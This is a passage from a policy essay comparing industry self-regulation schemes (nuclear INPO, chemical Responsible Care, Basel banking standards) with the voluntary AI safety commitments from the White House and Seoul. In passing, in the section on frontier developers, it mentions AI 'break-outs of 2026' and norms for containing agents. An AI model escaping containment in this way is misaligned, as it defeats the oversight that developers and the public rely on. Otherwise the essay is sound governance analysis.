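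INPO helped to unseat Philadelphia Electric's leaders, which few voluntary bodies have done at a large company. But its years of private criticism had achieved little at Peach Bottom until the NRC closed the plant, and by the time Pate wrote, the company needed the agency's permission to restart. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), which borrows Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", reports that INPO has also twice given the agency its assessment of a plant. Both times the NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

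However, the NRC was often lenient. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a commissioner who in 1985 accused the agency's majority of open hostility to its own mission. In the autumn of 2001, inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to close it. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* recounts that senior officials held the order back, partly to protect the plant's finances. The following February, workers found that leaking fluid had corroded a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel. INPO's visits had not prevented this either. The regulator behind a voluntary body may therefore not need to be strict from day to day, as long as companies believe it could close them down in a serious case, but a lenient regulator and a private inspector can both miss the same danger.

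### What Responsible Care asked of chemical companies

King and Lenox report that the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Apart from people who lived near a plant, the public did not distinguish between companies, so careless companies hurt the reputation of careful ones. Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership, and its members ratified the programme in October 1989.

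Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency response and relations with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, and care for products after sale. They listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, included "ongoing reduction" of waste but specified no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

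Each company assessed its own progress once a year in a report that its chief executive signed but no outsider had to check. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled one for doing so, partly because competition law restricts how far rivals may punish each other.

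Economists expect problems with such an arrangement. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) describes three that arise when one company's failure hurts a whole industry. Bad performers may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), members may adopt the codes on paper without doing the work (moral hazard), and companies that do nothing still benefit from the reputation that others build (free riding). But membership could also improve performance if members shame laggards, absorb new values at meetings and learn cheaper ways to cut pollution. The chemical industry is unusually good for testing these predictions because many companies never joined and federal law required both members and non-members to report their emissions.

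### Pollution rose, accidents fell

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the plants' reported releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit. Each plant's score was the difference between its estimated and actual emissions. Larger and better-known companies joined more often, as one would expect of firms with a reputation to protect. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business also joined more often.

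After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 points a year at company level, on a scale where one point is a standard deviation of plants' scores. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past. That method can detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that membership did not help than that it did harm.

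The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990 and by only about 2 among members. An association could easily have presented the overall fall as proof that its programme worked. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have shifted the attention of campaigners and officials to companies outside it. They also allow that members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were.

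Members may also have joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted help. A simple comparison with non-members would then make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a company joins but should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow may find it cheaper to join Responsible Care, but that pressure does not directly affect pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Any change in the Louisiana plant's pollution associated with joining is then more likely to come from membership.

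Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this increase offset nearly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain, because an earlier draft that used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee found no average effect distinguishable from zero. Its plausible range ran from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. Neither version found evidence of a substantial reduction. If members did pollute more, one likely reason is that the label protected them from outside pressure.

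The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership in Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both methods point to fewer accidents, even before Responsible Care required any outside checks.

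An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. The codes probably helped companies prevent accidents, which they already wanted to do, and probably had little effect on emissions, because companies would have had to pay for cuts that mainly benefited their neighbours. AI developers could likewise find it easier to follow norms on containing agents than norms that restrict releases.

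### What outside certification changed

The chemical association added outside checks gradually. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a preliminary draft, describes a voluntary peer review from 1996 that did not look for regulatory breaches or measure emissions. In 2002 the association announced a redesign. The industry responded to Lenox's criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

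From 2005 every member had to hire an accredited auditing firm to examine its headquarters and plants. The association required the first audits by the end of 2007 and a renewed certificate every three years. Critics of the early programme had asked for something like this, but researchers have not detected a benefit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible average effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

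The audits may still have helped. This comparison could miss a small benefit, and some companies may have improved between 2002 and 2005 because they knew the auditors were coming. The programme also had less left to add, since laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of its original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to the 2013 draft. But I think the design of the audit matters most.

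The auditors certify that a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They do not require it to meet any emissions limit, so a company can pass while polluting as much as before.

ISO's environmental management standard, ISO 14001, is a useful comparison because its certificates depend on outside audits and the chemical association modelled its own certificates on them. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Their companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, covers more than 3,000 facilities that the government regulates as major air polluters. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the standard has only weak monitoring and sanctions.

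Other studies of ISO 14001 have found mixed results. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites a 2005 study by King and others, which found a weak negative effect on emissions improvement, and a 2009 study by Russo, in which emissions fell the longer a facility stayed certified. Audits therefore seem to help in some settings. One possible reason for the contrast with Responsible Care is that companies seek ISO 14001 certification individually, often to show it to customers, whereas the chemical association imposed audits on every member, including those with no interest in improving.

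### Which explanations hold for frontier developers

The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than its reputation suggests. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a programme at the same time, which leaves no non-members for comparison. All US nuclear utilities joined INPO, and in the same years they faced new federal rules and gained experience. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how INPO put pressure on executives, but not of how many accidents it prevented. Researchers would also struggle to measure the effect of a norm that every frontier developer adopted at once.

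A shared reputation cannot explain the difference, because both industries had one. It gave companies a stronger reason to found a programme than to comply with it. King and Lenox observe that pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through public opinion, so their association could protect them by improving public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Nuclear utilities faced a bill under Price-Anderson as well as bad publicity. AI developers have also shared a reputation since the break-outs of 2026, and they too could try to repair it with announcements.

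The number of companies matters more. Suppose a safety measure costs one company 10 and brings the industry 100 in reputational benefits, shared equally among all companies. With 160 members, as Responsible Care had in 1996, each gains about 0.6, so no company would adopt the measure alone. With 50 companies, each gains 2, which is still too little. With the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, each gains about 11, so a developer has a reason to adopt the measure even if the others do nothing. But if the developer also loses 5 in sales to rivals, its total cost is 15, which is more than it gains.

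The comparison with nuclear utilities is least encouraging on competition. King and Lenox, citing Rees, note that government regulation reduced economic competition between the utilities. A utility that stopped a reactor for repairs did not usually lose customers to the utility in the next state, and it could lend its best operators to inspect that utility's plants. Frontier AI developers, however, sell similar products to the same customers. Anthropic would probably not let OpenAI's engineers watch it train a model for two weeks, and competition authorities might also object. An AI inspection body would therefore need inspectors who do not work for any of the developers.

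The chemical studies suggest that inspectors should examine what a company does and not only its procedures. The threshold in Test or Rush depends on the chance of detecting a skipped test, and an AI auditor who only confirms that a developer has a testing policy does little to raise that chance. Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. US chemical companies reported their emissions to a public database, but members of Responsible Care still improved no faster than other companies. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, or publicity from journalists and campaigners who can investigate individual firms.

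Expulsion punishes a company only if it needs to be a member. Nash points out that companies could enjoy many benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining, so expulsion from the chemical association was a mild threat even before it became clear that the association wouldn't expel anyone. By contrast, a utility outside INPO would have trouble getting insurance, and a US broker generally has to belong to FINRA, its industry's self-regulatory organisation, to deal with the public. A developer outside the Frontier Model Forum can still sell its models, but large customers or cloud providers could make membership of an AI body valuable by requiring it.

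The most important difference is probably that the NRC backed INPO's findings, whereas the chemical companies' federal regulator did not back their association's codes in the same way, although the evidence is mainly from case studies. King writes that effective programmes use the power of non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The US government can stop an AI release, as its order to suspend Fable 5 showed, but that order rested on export controls and gave developers little reason to expect another if they ignored a voluntary testing norm. A closer copy of the nuclear arrangement would let the body that inspects developers pass its worst findings to an agency with the power to act on them.

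### Insurers as support for AI norms

Insurers could supply some of the pressure that AI norms lack. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues for a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures, that would cover a few major developers for catastrophic losses. An insurer can refuse cover to a company that skips a safety practice, charge risky companies more, monitor its customers and pay for safety research. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the paper.

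A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a test costs 50 million dollars and lowers the chance of a 10-billion-dollar accident by one percentage point, saving an average of 100 million. A developer with assets of 2 billion would lose at most 2 billion, so the test is worth only 20 million to it and it skips the test. If five such developers form a mutual insurer and divide the loss equally, each pays 2 billion. The test is still worth only 20 million to the developer that has to run it, but it is worth 80 million to the other four combined. They therefore have a reason to make the test a condition of cover. Nuclear utilities are in much the same position under Price-Anderson.

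Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for part of the damage. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes failed to counter this. Some have underpriced premiums to win customers, and others have encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), whom Trout cites among the sceptics, draw lessons from cybersecurity about the limits of insurance for AI safety. Catastrophic risk is also hard to price because insurers have few past catastrophes on which to base estimates. A single mutual would have no competitors to undercut, but the developers it was supposed to discipline would own it and might agree on lenient conditions.

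Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear without government intervention, and proposes a law that would require developers to insure against catastrophic risks. The law would also bar them from using a pure captive, an insurer that a company sets up to cover only itself. Critics worry that this would displace direct regulation. Such a law would also make the norm voluntary only in form, since a developer could not operate without cover and could not get cover without following the norm. INPO's hold over its members has a similar basis. In 1975, four years before the utilities founded INPO, Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act to make them share the cost of each other's accidents.

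## The Basel Committee and bank capital

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards for banks around the world but has no authority over any of them. Its best-known standards concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of rich countries, founded the Committee at the end of 1974. Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States had both collapsed that year. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, writes in its *History* that the two failures showed how poorly countries supervised banks' international business.

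The Committee's members were senior supervisors with power over banks in their own countries, but they gave the Committee no such power. Its conclusions "do not have, and were never intended to have, legal force", according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee and Its Membership*. The Committee publishes standards and expects each country's authorities to implement them in whatever way suits their own system.

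### The 8 per cent rule

In the early 1980s several Latin American countries could not repay their debts, and the Committee worried that the main international banks had too little capital for the risks they were taking. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, a common rule was meant to make the banking system more stable and to remove the competitive advantage of banks in countries with lax requirements. The Committee published a draft in December 1987 and the final Basel Capital Accord in July 1988. The accord gave international banks until the end of 1992 to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets.

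Risk-weighting means counting safe assets at less than their full value. *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, by the political scientist Oatley, lists the accord's four weights. A small bank with assets of 100 million dollars can illustrate them.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of rich-country governments | 15 million | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to rich-country banks | 25 million | 20% | 5 million |
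| Mortgages | 30 million | 50% | 15 million |
| Loans to companies | 30 million | 100% | 30 million |
| Total | 100 million | | 50 million |

The bank needs 4 million in capital (8 per cent of 50 million) and can borrow the other 96 million. If it lends another 10 million to companies, it needs 800,000 more in capital. If it buys 10 million in government bonds instead, it needs no extra capital.

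A rival in a country with a 4 per cent rule could run the same business on 2 million. If each bank earns 400,000 a year, the first bank earns 10 per cent on its shareholders' money, and the rival earns 20 per cent, less the interest on the extra 2 million it has borrowed. Raising the requirement alone therefore puts a country's own banks at a disadvantage, even if the country would gladly raise it together with others. Regulators in this position may be in an assurance game, like the developers in Test or Rush.

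The rule's precision made it possible to check, but also possible to game. If the bank replaced its 30 million in loans to top-rated companies with the same amount in loans to heavily indebted start-ups, it would earn more interest and take much more risk, but still need only 4 million in capital. Oatley adds that banks could package their best loans as securities and move them off their books, leaving weaker loans behind. He cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used in this way accounted for more than a quarter of total assets at the ten largest US banks. A pass mark on an AI safety test would create a similar temptation to do well on the test without making the model safer.

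### Why adoption spread

More than 100 countries adopted the accord, and most of them had no seat on the Committee when it wrote the rules. Many countries also adopted its successor, Basel II, although neither accord was formally binding (Lyngen, *Basel III*, 2012).

One reason is that banks already had regulators with legal powers. Once a national authority had copied the 8 per cent rule into its regulations, a bank that fell short had to answer to that authority. Committee members now promise in their charter to apply the standards fully to their international banks, though they may set stricter rules. The promise is only a political commitment by governments, but the national rules that result are legally binding on banks.

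Countries outside the Committee had to consider how others would treat their banks. A foreign bank's London branch can cause trouble in Britain even if the bank's main supervisor is abroad. In 1975 the Committee had published the Concordat, a set of principles for dividing supervision of such branches between the home and host countries. A host that relies partly on a foreign supervisor needs some way to judge it, and the capital accord provided a convenient one. A country that wanted its banks to expand abroad therefore had a reason to adopt the accord even if it had no interest in the Committee's aims.

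Oatley observes that market participants also judge a bank's health by its capital ratio, so investors and other banks would presumably charge more to lend to a bank with a low one. The ratio was useful for this only because many banks calculated it in roughly the same way. Each country that adopted the accord made it more awkward for the rest to stay out.

For two decades the Committee had no systematic way to publicise which members kept their promises. In January 2012 its oversight body approved the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. The Committee now reports twice a year on each member's progress in adopting the standards. Teams of supervisors from other countries also compare a member's rules with the Basel text and assess how much any differences matter. Between 2012 and 2016 they reviewed the capital rules of every member. BIS reports that many countries brought their rules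 closer to the standard during the reviews, although the Committee could not fine anyone.

That is encouraging for a body without penalties, although it comes from the institution that hosts the Committee. The reviews also mainly examine a country's written rules, and banks can apply the same rules very differently. The Committee's own research found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets, and investors lost faith in the reported ratios during the 2007–2009 financial crisis. *The Role of the Basle Standards*, a University of Cambridge working paper, proposed a global supervisor with a more active role in securing compliance, but governments never created one.

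### A shared solution or American pressure

Political scientists disagree about why the 1988 accord happened. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, emphasises a problem that governments shared. Banks had invented new financial instruments and practices, national rules could no longer keep global banks safe, and governments negotiated because they increasingly understood the risks. On this account, a common standard let each country make its banks safer without making them less competitive.

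Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the accord offered no joint gains and that American politicians wanted to solve a domestic problem and shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. Oatley's later article gives the background. The nine largest US commercial banks had lent 140 per cent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. When those countries could not repay the loans, the International Monetary Fund needed more money to lend to them, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress agreed to pay but demanded higher capital requirements for the banks. The banks objected that they were already losing business to Japanese competitors with looser rules, so Congress tied the increase to an international agreement.

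This history shows what American politicians wanted, but not that other countries lost. A government can seek an advantage for its own banks and still propose something that benefits everyone. How the negotiations ended is better evidence for Oatley and Nabors. They find that other countries agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to rule out leaving things as they were. In January 1987 American and British regulators had announced their own common standard, and other governments had reason to fear that their banks would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. This pressure would have been less necessary if the accord had plainly benefited everyone.

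A plan to raise costs for Japanese banks is a weaker explanation for the accord's later spread, since most of the countries that adopted it had no large banks competing with American ones. But the spread does not prove that the 8 per cent rule was a good one either, because once the main financial centres had adopted it, joining would have made sense for almost anyone. American power probably explains much of who set the standard and when, while the advantages of a shared standard explain why it spread. Even those who accept a standard still dispute its costs. *Distributional Consequences* (Lall 2014) describes intense battles over Basel II and III among large international banks, smaller regional lenders and banks in emerging markets.

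Adopting the standards also did not guarantee safety. The Cato Institute's *International Banking Regulation* claims that experts broadly agree the 1988 risk categories made the financial system less stable and failed to put banks on an equal competitive footing. Cato is a libertarian think tank that generally distrusts regulation, but BIS itself acknowledges that banks entered the 2007 crisis with too much debt and too little cash in reserve, after nearly two decades of Basel standards.

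### Waiting for one another over Basel III

The Committee responded to the crisis with Basel III, which it published in December 2010 and completed in 2017. Nine years later, the three main Western jurisdictions had not fully implemented it. Much of the delay concerned the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which changes how much capital banks must hold against trading losses.

In 2023 the US Federal Reserve estimated that its plan for the remaining rules would raise capital requirements for the affected banks by 16 per cent (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). After heavy lobbying by the banks, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies withdrew that plan and in March 2026 issued new proposals, which would instead cut requirements for the big Wall Street banks by about 5 per cent (Portfolio.hu, *Lazít a Fed*, 2026). A cut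 doesn't necessarily breach the Basel standards, which only set minimums. The proposals contained no deadline for the rules to take effect (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the agency expected to finish the rules soon. Portfolio.hu took this to mean before the end of the year, while EconoTimes noted that she gave no specific date.

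The EU has applied every other part of Basel III since January 2025, but it has postponed the trading rules twice, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027. In June 2026 the European Commission decided to start them on that date but soften them for three years. The AFME, a lobby group for banks in Europe, says a multiplier will effectively offset any increase in capital until 2029. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* reports that the Commission said it wanted to see how the United States and Britain would apply the same standards. In early August the European Parliament and EU governments were still examining the measure, which they could veto. The Commission is also working on permanent changes, again to keep European banks level with American ones, according to Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*.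 In early December it was still deciding what those changes would be.

Britain published its final rules in January 2026. Most take effect in January 2027, a year later than planned. The part that lets banks use their own models to calculate trading risk follows in January 2028 (A&O Shearman, *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards*, 2026). In April, British regulators were still reviewing the American and European proposals before settling that part (Devasabai, *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*, 2026).

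The EU and Britain were therefore watching each other and the United States, whose delay had more to do with a domestic fight with its banks. A text from the Council of the EU explains that European law requires the Commission to monitor how other countries apply the trading rules. If they deviate significantly, the Commission may postpone the EU's rules for up to two years and amend them for up to three. OpenAI's exception for competitors without comparable safeguards is similar but has no time limit.

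The EU went ahead with most of Basel III while the American rules were unfinished, which is fairly good evidence that the standard influenced its behaviour. But it held back on the rules for trading, where banks can easily compete across borders, according to the Council text. Frontier developers also sell their models across borders, so a rule on model releases would probably face the same competitive pressure.

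### Were the standards ever voluntary?

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) objects that the Basel standards were not voluntary in practice, because national regulators enforced Basel III. It makes the same point about the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries established in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignored those standards risked being blacklisted in the financial markets. Brookings concludes that AI standards need comparable enforcement, because they would be only suggestions if compliance were voluntary.

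The objection is right about banks but less so about governments. A German bank has to obey German capital rules, but nobody could force Germany to adopt the Basel text, and the delays to Basel III show that governments were free to wait. The Committee coordinated regulators without binding enforcement, and the regulators then imposed binding rules on banks. The case therefore supports the claim that an international body can work without legal power, but not the claim that companies will follow its norms when nobody has the legal power to enforce them.

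AI has very little of the domestic enforcement that this arrangement relies on. Few countries have a regulator that can make a frontier developer run a test or delay a release. The EU is a partial exception because its AI Act is binding. Elsewhere, a committee of AI institutes could agree on a good testing standard, but its members might be unable to enforce it at home.

However, such a committee could start with three regulators rather than 100 countries, if they had the necessary powers, because all nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index are based in the United States, China or the EU. The United States and China would both have to agree, and either could delay the other, much as the United States has delayed Europe on trading rules.

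Another way to put pressure on those who ignore a standard is through the people who do business with them, as the FATF's blacklist does. A designated body could similarly publish a list of developers that had not run the agreed tests. But banks must answer to their own regulators when they deal with a blacklisted country, while most cloud providers and large customers have no comparable reason to avoid a developer that skipped a test.

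## Company commitments at the White House and in Seoul, 2023 to 2026

National regulators with legal powers apply the Basel standards to banks. Governments had no such regulators when they first tried to set norms for frontier AI developers, so they asked the companies for promises. The White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023, and nine more companies signed later. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained a second set from sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit. Neither set carried penalties, and enough time has passed to compare the promises with what the companies did.

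### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means attacking them to find flaws, with both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
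3. protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. label AI-generated audio and images, for example with a watermark;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose;
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

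The July text covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so it did not apply to a model that only matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. In September the White House changed the test to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

The text of the White House commitments is three pages long. As Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), it does not state what would count as keeping a promise. For instance, companies "commit generally" to protecting children. The White House also did not set up a way to monitor compliance. The Trump administration left the commitments in place when it rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

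### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point for a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording, so the companies may also have read their promises in different ways.

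OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, and the average was 53.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Eight companies that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74% |
| Ten companies outside the Forum | 41% |

The July group had two more months to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' existing business better. The individual scores support this. Six of the seven July signatories are the six Forum members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, less than the September average. One company is weak evidence, but the difference between the groups seems to have more to do with being a large AI developer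 than with signing early. The Forum's technical reports may have helped its members, though those companies also have the most staff and receive the most scrutiny.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92 per cent. Many earned these points automatically because they make no audio or image models. Among the eight that do, the average was still 84 per cent, higher than for any other commitment. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that had already written a technical standard for labelling content, so they did not have to work out separately what keeping the promise meant.

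The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where at least ten of the sixteen got zero. The paper gives the average for this as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, apparently because it scores Palantir in two ways. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 per cent, which is surprisingly low given that a reward scheme works only if people hear about it.

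Companies scored an average of 35 per cent on red-teaming, the commitment closest to pre-deployment testing. Only seven had published evidence of testing their models internally, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every type of risk listed in the commitment. The companies' public record was strongest on commitments that required little of them. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which they already had a marketing reason to do, and all sixteen belonged to a forum for sharing safety information because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, however, had agreed to share non-public information with the government.

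### What public evidence leaves out

Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well might therefore score zero because it publishes nothing about its defences, partly to avoid helping attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company published evidence on each of the weight-security questions, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

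The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a positive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse, although the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such abuse. The researchers also took companies' documents at face value because they could not inspect what happened inside the companies.

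Even perfect information about 2024 would not show whether the commitments changed anything. Suppose one company met 20 of the 30 criteria before it signed and 22 afterwards, while another went from 5 to 22. Both would score 73 per cent, but only the second could have been greatly affected by the commitments. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies that never joined, before and after the programme began. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. They recommend that companies report six months after signing on what they did for each commitment and what they would have done without it. Companies would have a motive to exaggerate the difference, but a dated report would at least give outsiders claims to check.

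Their other two recommendations are that commitments should specify what evidence would count as success and should fit the company making them. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them. Anthropic has published a page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments, which any signatory could copy with little effort.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

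The Seoul commitments were easier to check because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework, now usually called a frontier safety policy, had to explain how the company would measure the severe risks of its models and set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. According to Total Telecom, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks.

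The Seoul signatories were more international than those at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia as well as the United States. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists their policies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table below draws on that list and on METR's earlier comparisons.

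| What they published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A policy before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| A policy after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A related document, but no policy on severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No policy | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Magic and Naver published their policies in 2024, well before the deadline. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, before or as the Paris summit opened. xAI had only a draft by then and did not finish its policy until August. Eight of the twenty signatories have published no policy of the kind they promised, and the Seoul text provides no consequence for that. Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the government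 replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

Three of the eight are Chinese. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed in Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, although in December 2024 they and other Chinese companies made separate safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, seven signed the Seoul commitments and five have published a policy. The four without one are Mistral and the index's three Chinese companies. If containing a danger depends on the least careful developer, as in the version of Test or Rush where everyone must test, the Seoul commitments did not secure even the first step.

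### Where the policies agree

In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve published policies.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight of the company's compliance | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
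| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies explain how they will revise their policies, but only eight explain when they would stop developing a model. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, although thresholds were central to what they had promised. So only nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have published a policy with such thresholds.

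The companies that do set thresholds mostly worry about the same three dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. But they define their thresholds differently. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind looks for additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which might exclude help that a rival's model already offers. A single model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's.

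Cohere's policy differs more from the rest. It lists harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory decisions, which are serious but are not the mass-casualty risks that concern other companies.

The companies' safety policies have converged much more in format than in content. This is roughly what one would expect from the Seoul text, which made publishing a policy the obvious thing to do but let each company choose its own thresholds. Governments had hoped to agree on common thresholds by the Paris summit, but the summit ended without any. The "comparable safeguards" in OpenAI's exception for competitors therefore still have no agreed meaning.

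### Did Seoul cause the policies?

The Seoul summit cannot have caused the first policies, because they came before it. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2024) records that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had detailed policies before the summit. Anthropic (2026) claims that its own policy encouraged them, since both adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and OpenAI might already have been working on the same idea. Still, the sequence fits the theory that a prominent first example can become a focal point without help from any government. However, Google DeepMind published only days before the summit, so it may also have wanted something to show there.

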